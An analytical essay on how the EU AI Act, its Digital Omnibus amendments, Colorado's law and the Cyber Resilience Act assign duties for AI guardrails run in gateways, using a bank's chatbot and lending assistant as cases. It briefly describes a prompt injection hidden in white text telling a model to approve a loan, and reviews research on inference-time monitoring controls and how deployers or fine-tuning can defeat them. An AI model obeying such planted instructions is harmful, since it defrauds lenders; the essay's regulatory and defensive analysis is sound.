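Economists have a good argument for letting companies divide losses by contract. Total costs are lowest when each risk falls on whoever can prevent or insure it most cheaply, and the companies know better than a court who that is. The bank knows its customers and chooses the threshold. A vendor with unlimited liability would have to charge every client more to cover losses caused by the most careless one, and a single faulty update could bankrupt it if fifty banks claimed at once. On this view, a liability cap allows the vendor to charge its clients less.

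The argument works only if the customer can judge what it is buying. Suppose a failure that would cost the bank €2 million has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is €2,000. The vendor could prevent it by spending €500 a year on better testing, which would leave the two companies better off overall. But if the contract caps the vendor's liability at €20,000, the vendor's own expected loss is only €20, so it has little reason to spend the money. A bank that could see the difference would pay €500 more for the better filter, but vendors publish few error rates, and the bank has trouble measuring the filter's misses itself. Concern for its reputation might give the vendor a reason to test more, but only if customers find out about its failures.

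Unequal bargaining power makes this worse, because a small lender that has to accept a standard contract cannot insist on test results or a higher liability cap. The directive helps small companies mainly when they are suppliers. If a large manufacturer agrees not to pursue a small software firm for the firm's share of the compensation, the directive upholds that agreement. It does not give similar protection to a small customer who has to pay most of the bill because of a large vendor's cap. It leaves that question to national law, and German courts, for instance, can strike down unfair standard terms even between businesses.

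The efficiency argument has little force for people outside the contract. The family didn't receive a lower price in exchange for the vendor's cap, and could not have chosen another classifier. The directive sensibly gives the injured person the full amount first and lets the companies argue about shares afterwards. That protects an injured customer's family, but not customers who lose only money, time or an answer they needed. A badly set filter will harm far more customers in these ways than through injury.

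## Regulation that assumes one deployer

Unlike liability law, which determines who pays after a failure, regulation gives companies duties before one happens. The EU's AI Act gives most of its duties to providers and deployers. It has no separate role for a gateway vendor or a platform team, so they have duties under the Act only if they fit one of its existing roles.

### The two roles

*Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a bank that builds a chatbot and runs it under its own name is both its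 provider and its deployer.

Either role can belong to a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". A department of a company is normally none of these, so the bank holds the role rather than its teams.

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, education and assessing creditworthiness. A bank's support chatbot is in neither group. Its self-harm filter arguably meets the Act's definition of a safety component, but a safety component makes a system high-risk only in certain regulated products or in critical infrastructure. The Act's main rules on deployers and suppliers therefore don't apply to the chatbot that missed the customer with the mortgage. The bank must tell customers that they are talking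 to a machine and support AI literacy among the staff who operate the system, which would include platform engineers, but neither duty requires the filter to work.

To see how the main rules would work, suppose the bank also has a lending assistant that reads mortgage applications and scores applicants' creditworthiness. This system is high-risk. Its traffic goes through the same gateway, where one guardrail removes personal data and another blocks documents that contain hidden instructions to the model, such as a command in white text to approve the loan.

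### What a deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of a high-risk system's deployer. Four of them affect guardrails:

- Use the system according to the provider's instructions.
- Assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Monitor the system. If following the instructions may create a serious risk, inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use.
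- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that the logs are under the deployer's control.

A deployer that controls the input data must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. A gateway can give the bank this control without anyone planning it. For example, if the guardrail for personal data deletes every date, including those the assistant needs to work out how long someone has been employed, the platform team has changed the data used for the credit score.

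Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance, and they keep the logs with the records those rules require. Whether anyone at a bank has to watch the filter would then depend on how its financial supervisor applies those rules to software.

Awkwardly, the condition on logs lets a company reduce its duty by signing a contract that gives it less control over them. If a vendor stores the guardrail's logs and the bank can't export them, the bank could argue that they are outside its control and that it has no duty to keep them.

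### Becoming a provider, and agreements with suppliers

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer or any other third party takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these can happen gradually. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant, which some personnel staff then use to compare job candidates. It is unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. A platform team might be the first to notice this use, because the requests pass through its gateway.

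Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they offer is a general-purpose model.

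The agreement is between the supplier and the provider. A company that is only a deployer has no right to one under this article.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It was officially published on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later, less than a week before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

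The Council of the EU's text moves the start date of the rules for Annex III systems, such as the lending assistant, to 2 December 2027, and of those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's timeline gives the same dates. Some secondary sources get this wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues, for example, write that the high-risk obligations have applied since 2 August 2026, the original date. As of December 2026, no deployer has a duty under Article 26, and no guardrail vendor has to sign an agreement under Article 25.

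The high-risk rules will apply to systems already in service before December 2027, such as a lending assistant, only after a significant change in their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The Omnibus also made suppliers' duties more specific. When a new company becomes the provider, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

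Breaching these duties, or the duty to have a written agreement, can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the new clause covers "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator doesn't include component suppliers, so a vendor of simple routing software could argue that it is exempt. A vendor of a trained classifier has a weaker case, because the classifier is itself an AI system and the vendor is its provider.

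One part of the Omnibus concerns guardrails directly. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems that could foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council give runtime prompt guardrails and content filters as examples. However, only the provider has to supply these safeguards, and a deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system to produce such material on purpose. A design studio that rents an image generator therefore does not break the ban as a deployer if its platform team accidentally switches off the filter in the gateway and a harmless request then produces a forbidden image.

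### Four gateways

The bank's position under Articles 25 and 26 depends on who runs the gateway and who supplied the lending assistant.

| Gateway | Who can change the filter | What the Act requires of them |
|---|---|---|
| The bank runs its own | The bank's platform team | The bank's duties as deployer, and as provider if it built the assistant |
| A vendor's managed guardrail, left on its defaults | The vendor; the bank can change the settings the vendor exposes | The vendor needs an agreement with the assistant's provider, which may not be the bank |
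| An open-source gateway | The bank; volunteers can change future versions | The volunteers owe no agreement |
| A group company's gateway for several subsidiaries | The group company | Probably an agreement with each subsidiary that is a provider |

The first case is legally the simplest but still easy to get wrong. If the bank bought the assistant, the assistant's instructions may require certain filter settings. An engineer who has never seen those instructions could put the bank in breach with a single edit to the gateway.

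When three companies are involved, Article 25 can leave none of them with a duty to make an agreement about the managed guardrail. If the bank had built the assistant itself, it would have to make an agreement with the guardrail vendor. But suppose the bank bought the assistant from a software company and then added the guardrail. The bank has a contract with the vendor but isn't the assistant's provider. The software company is the provider, but it has no contract with the vendor and may not know that the guardrail exists. Read literally, Article 25 might still require an agreement between the software company and the vendor. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about that system. On that reading, no one would have to make an agreement about the guardrail, and the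 bank would be relying on a default threshold without a right under Article 25 to ask how the vendor tested it.

Any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A vendor that replaces its classifier might therefore become the provider of a bank's lending assistant without knowing that the assistant exists. A regulator would probably avoid this result, perhaps by treating the update as the bank's responsibility.

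An open-source gateway gives the bank plenty of control, because the bank's engineers can read and change the code, but no supplier has a duty to answer their questions. The exemption depends on how the supplier offers the software, so a company that publishes free code and also sells a hosted version would probably need an agreement for the hosted service. An open-weight model that only labels text as safe or unsafe probably qualifies for the exemption too, because it is not general-purpose.

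A corporate group is different because each subsidiary is a separate legal person. A German and a Spanish subsidiary might each run a lending assistant through a gateway that a sister company operates in Ireland. Each subsidiary is a deployer, and the Irish company supplies a component. If the Irish company had the assistant built and supplied it under its own name, it would be the provider. If it also dictated how the subsidiaries used the assistant, it might be a deployer as well, because the definition does not limit a system to one deployer. The Omnibus groups companies in the same undertaking to determine which authority supervises certain AI systems, but it does not merge their duties.

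### Whether a new threshold makes a new system

A substantial modification can turn a deployer into a provider, so the bank needs to know whether changing a threshold is a substantial modification. Under the Act, a change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

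Suppose the software company relied on the filter that catches hidden instructions when it assessed the lending assistant, and documented tests at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. The bank could move the threshold from 0.5 to 0.55 and stay within the range the company planned for. But if the platform team raises it to 0.8 to stop false alarms in another product, more applicants could slip instructions past the filter. That would plausibly affect compliance, because the Act requires high-risk systems to resist manipulation. The bank could then become the provider and need a new conformity assessment.

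If the bank had added the filter itself, the answer would be less clear. The software company's assessment would not have relied on the filter, so loosening it might only return the assistant to the condition the company assessed.

No settled rule covers these cases. Schnurr lists reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails and changed safety thresholds among the changes that may affect compliance. In the closest worked example, a personnel department uses the vendor's configuration screen to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for shortlisting candidates. The risks may shift even though nobody has changed the code or the training data. Schnurr doesn't decide whether this change qualifies, and asks the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and don't.

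A stricter threshold could also be a substantial modification. If the bank lowered it to 0.2, the filter might reject many honest applications, perhaps disproportionately from people who write in certain languages.

Providers decide how many settings to assess. Testing a wide range costs them more but lets customers tune the filter freely, while testing a narrow range moves the burden of testing to customers. Schnurr also suggests periodically reviewing the combined effect of small changes that together amount to a large one, but acknowledges the extra cost. For thresholds, the provider could more cheaply publish the range it tested, and the bank could set its gateway to reject values outside that range.

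### The argument that the duties miss the people in control

The four cases make it possible to test a general criticism of laws like the AI Act:

1. The law places its duties on providers and deployers.
2. Meeting those duties requires control over the safeguards and knowledge of how they work.
3. When guardrails run in a gateway, other people have that control and knowledge.
4. The duties therefore miss the people in control.

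*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* supports much of this for AI in general. It argues that regulators assume a regulated company can predict and control the risks of its activities and explain its failures, although its suppliers hold much of the necessary knowledge and control. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential or not realise they have created a risk. The paper mainly concerns AI that acts autonomously, and it does not examine gateways.

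The first premise is roughly true. Suppliers do have duties under Article 25, but these exist to help the provider comply.

Only some of the bank's duties require it to understand or control its filters. To monitor a system properly, the bank needs to know what the filters block and miss. But it can tell loan applicants that it uses AI without knowing anything about the filters or controlling them. When the lending assistant becomes dangerous, the bank has to suspend it, which requires a way to turn it off but not the ability to retrain a classifier. The Act also limits the deployer's duties on logs and input data to those it controls.

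The third premise is the weakest, because the platform team and the application team usually belong to the same legal entity. A filter controlled by the bank's platform team is therefore controlled by the bank. A regulator can fine the bank without working out which team made the mistake, and the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. It would be odd if a company could escape a duty by splitting a job between two departments.

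This reply settles who is legally responsible, but someone in the bank still has to do the work. If the compliance department assigns oversight to the application team, and that team can't get a threshold changed, the duty has in practice fallen to people without control. The Act partly addresses this by requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system have the "necessary competence, training and authority". A regulator could argue that an overseer who can only file a request with the platform team lacks that authority. The bank might reply that the power to reject the assistant's scores or stop using it is enough. Either way, the requirement gives an application team a useful argument when it asks for editing rights.

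When one company is responsible, it has good reason to obtain control over outside suppliers by contract. If the bank faces a large fine for poor monitoring, it can demand error rates, notice of updates and access to logs before it buys a guardrail. Holding one company responsible, rather than dividing the duty among five, also means that the authorities know whom to contact and a loan applicant doesn't have to find out who supplied the filter. As with liability caps, though, relying on contracts for control works badly for a small lender buying on standard terms.

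The criticism therefore fails for a gateway that the bank runs itself, including one built from open-source code. It is stronger for a managed guardrail that a deployer has added to someone else's system, and for a gateway that a group company runs for its subsidiaries. The image generator shows the mismatch clearly, because the ban requires one company to supply safeguards that another company can switch off.

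A larger gap exists regardless of the number of deployers. Many gateway guardrails protect systems that are not high-risk, such as the bank's support chatbot, and Article 26 imposes no duty on anyone for these systems.

### Colorado's law

Colorado's law also separates the companies that develop AI from those that use it. The first version, passed in 2024, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators delayed it, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, neither version imposes any duties.

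The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Developers must give deployers documentation about intended uses and known limitations. Deployers must notify people that they use the technology and, after an adverse decision, explain its role and give the person a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

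This law would probably cover the lending assistant. It would not cover the support chatbot, so it would not help the customer whose veiled threat of suicide the chatbot missed. A guardrail vendor is unlikely to count as a developer unless its filter influences the decision, for instance by discarding applications before anyone scores them. Colorado's approach would help an applicant rejected that way, who could ask for a human review without knowing that a gateway was involved.

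### Secure by default in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead places duties on the manufacturers of hardware and software that connect to a device or network, regardless of who later deploys them. Manufacturers must ship these products in a secure default configuration and let users restore it. The only exception is a product tailor-made for a business customer that agrees otherwise. Most of the law's duties apply from 11 December 2027.

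Gateway software that a company sells for customers to install would normally count as such a product. If it shipped with a default password and an administration page open to the internet, the manufacturer would probably be in breach. The law may not cover a gateway sold purely as a cloud service, and it does not cover open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

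The law protects cybersecurity and does not cover harmful content as such, so it would be hard to use against a gateway whose self-harm check is off by default. The case for applying it to a filter for hidden instructions is stronger, because such instructions can be used to attack a system. A regulator might ask why the manufacturer left that filter off, but the law doesn't clearly require one.

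A similar duty for content would make vendors responsible for the defaults they ship, whether or not the customer's system was high-risk. Security engineers can usually agree that a standard password is bad, but no single self-harm threshold suits both a crisis service and a crime novelist. The duty would therefore work better if it covered only whether a check is on and what the vendor must disclose about the check's errors.

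### A named owner and a record of changes

A simpler remedy is for each organisation to name an owner for every control and record each change, including the reason for it and any tests that support it. UK financial regulation already makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm's business. Dated records are useful because, as Chaturvedi and colleagues note, providers change safety layers after release, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later.

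A gateway that serves fifty applications and checks four categories of harm in both prompts and answers can have 400 thresholds. One platform engineer who signed for all of them couldn't know whether each was right, and would mainly be someone to blame. Naming one owner per application makes more sense, because each would have eight thresholds to understand and the authority to get them changed.

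Owners may also become too cautious, as platform teams do, unless managers judge them on wrongful blocks as well as missed threats. The record covers only the bank's own changes unless the contract requires the vendor to report its updates.

### Duties in proportion to control and knowledge

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes another remedy, dividing duties along the supply chain by each party's contribution, knowledge and control. The regulated user would still hold primary responsibility. For the lending assistant, the vendor would be responsible for testing its classifier, and the bank would still answer for the classifier's use.

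The proposal is fair, but it could reward companies for arranging to know less, as the rule on logs already does. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by adopting Thompson's rule that deliberate or negligent ignorance is no excuse.

Shared duties are also harder to enforce. Before acting, an authority would have to work out what each company knew, and five companies could spend years disputing their shares of the responsibility. Keeping one company primarily responsible avoids much of this, because the authority can order that company to fix the system while the dispute continues.

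### Information duties on suppliers

Better information would help the responsible company whether or not lawmakers divide its duties. Schnurr's June 2026 paper on information sharing, published by the Brussels think tank CERRE, considers how Article 25 should work in long supply chains. Schnurr prefers a chain in which each company gets information from its own suppliers and passes it on, rather than every supplier dealing directly with the provider of the high-risk system. In such a chain, the bank would ask its cloud provider about a model, and the cloud provider would ask the lab.

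A chain is practical because a provider often can't identify all the companies behind its suppliers. But Article 25 mentions only agreements with the provider, and Schnurr acknowledges that it largely leaves open what companies further up must pass along. If one company in the chain doesn't answer, every company below it could be left uninformed.

The paper would limit requests to information that the provider needs for a specific legal duty. The more a component affects the system's risks, the more the provider could ask. General facts could be public, test results could go to the customer in confidence, and the most sensitive material could go to an authority or a trusted third party. By this standard, the provider of the lending assistant could ask much more about a filter that is its main protection against hidden instructions than about the software that counts tokens. For example, it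 could ask for the filter's error rates at each threshold and in each language.

Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they marketed a product for such uses or knowingly accepted them. This is sensible because a small vendor shouldn't acquire the duties of the lending business when one customer misuses its product. But if most guardrail vendors ruled out high-risk uses, providers of high-risk systems would have fewer filters to choose from, and some might choose open-source filters whose developers owe them no information. CERRE's members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project. Microsoft sells content filters, so it has an interest in how far these duties extend, although Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the conclusions.

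The most useful addition would give deployers the same right to information when they attach a guardrail themselves. They already have a contract with the vendor, so the vendor would not owe information to a party it has no contract with.

### Duties on the intermediaries

Regulators could also place duties directly on the companies that carry AI traffic, such as clouds and gateway vendors. Banking law is a precedent, since it requires banks to check customers' identities and report suspicious payments. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews proposals to use cloud companies in a similar way and asks which controls could operate while a model is answering requests (inference time).

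Ansari classified twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, using evidence from four vendors. For fifteen of them, a major commercial provider already runs the underlying technology in production, though it may not be complete or reliable enough for a regulator to depend on. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, matching Ansari's ratings on five and differing by one point on the other two.

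The readiness also holds only if the deployer cooperates and any user trying to defeat the controls has low to medium capability. (Ansari uses "deployer" to mean whoever serves the model's answers, which differs slightly from the AI Act's meaning.) An uncooperative deployer could lie about which model it was running, or interfere with the system meant to prove which one it was. No mechanism was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Fine-tuning (further training) can remove controls inside a model, but controls on the platform around it can remain.

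That last result supports using gateways, because a filter outside the model keeps working when someone retrains the model. But a company that wants to avoid the filter can run an open-weight model on its own machines without a gateway. Duties on intermediaries would therefore do more to prevent mistakes by cooperative customers than to stop determined abuse.

Checking each request intrudes on privacy far more than checking who rents a cluster of computers to train a model. A cloud company that had to judge content for thousands of customers would probably choose strict settings to protect itself, and a hospital and a school would have to use the same ones.

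Narrower duties avoid most of these problems because they cover only what an intermediary already controls. Regulators could require a gateway vendor to tell customers before it changes a classifier, let them export their logs, and report clearly when a check did not run. None of this requires the vendor to read more messages or judge whether someone should get a loan. Larger vendors could absorb the cost fairly easily. A volunteer project could not reasonably promise to notify users it doesn't know, so a bank that uses its software would have to track changes itself.
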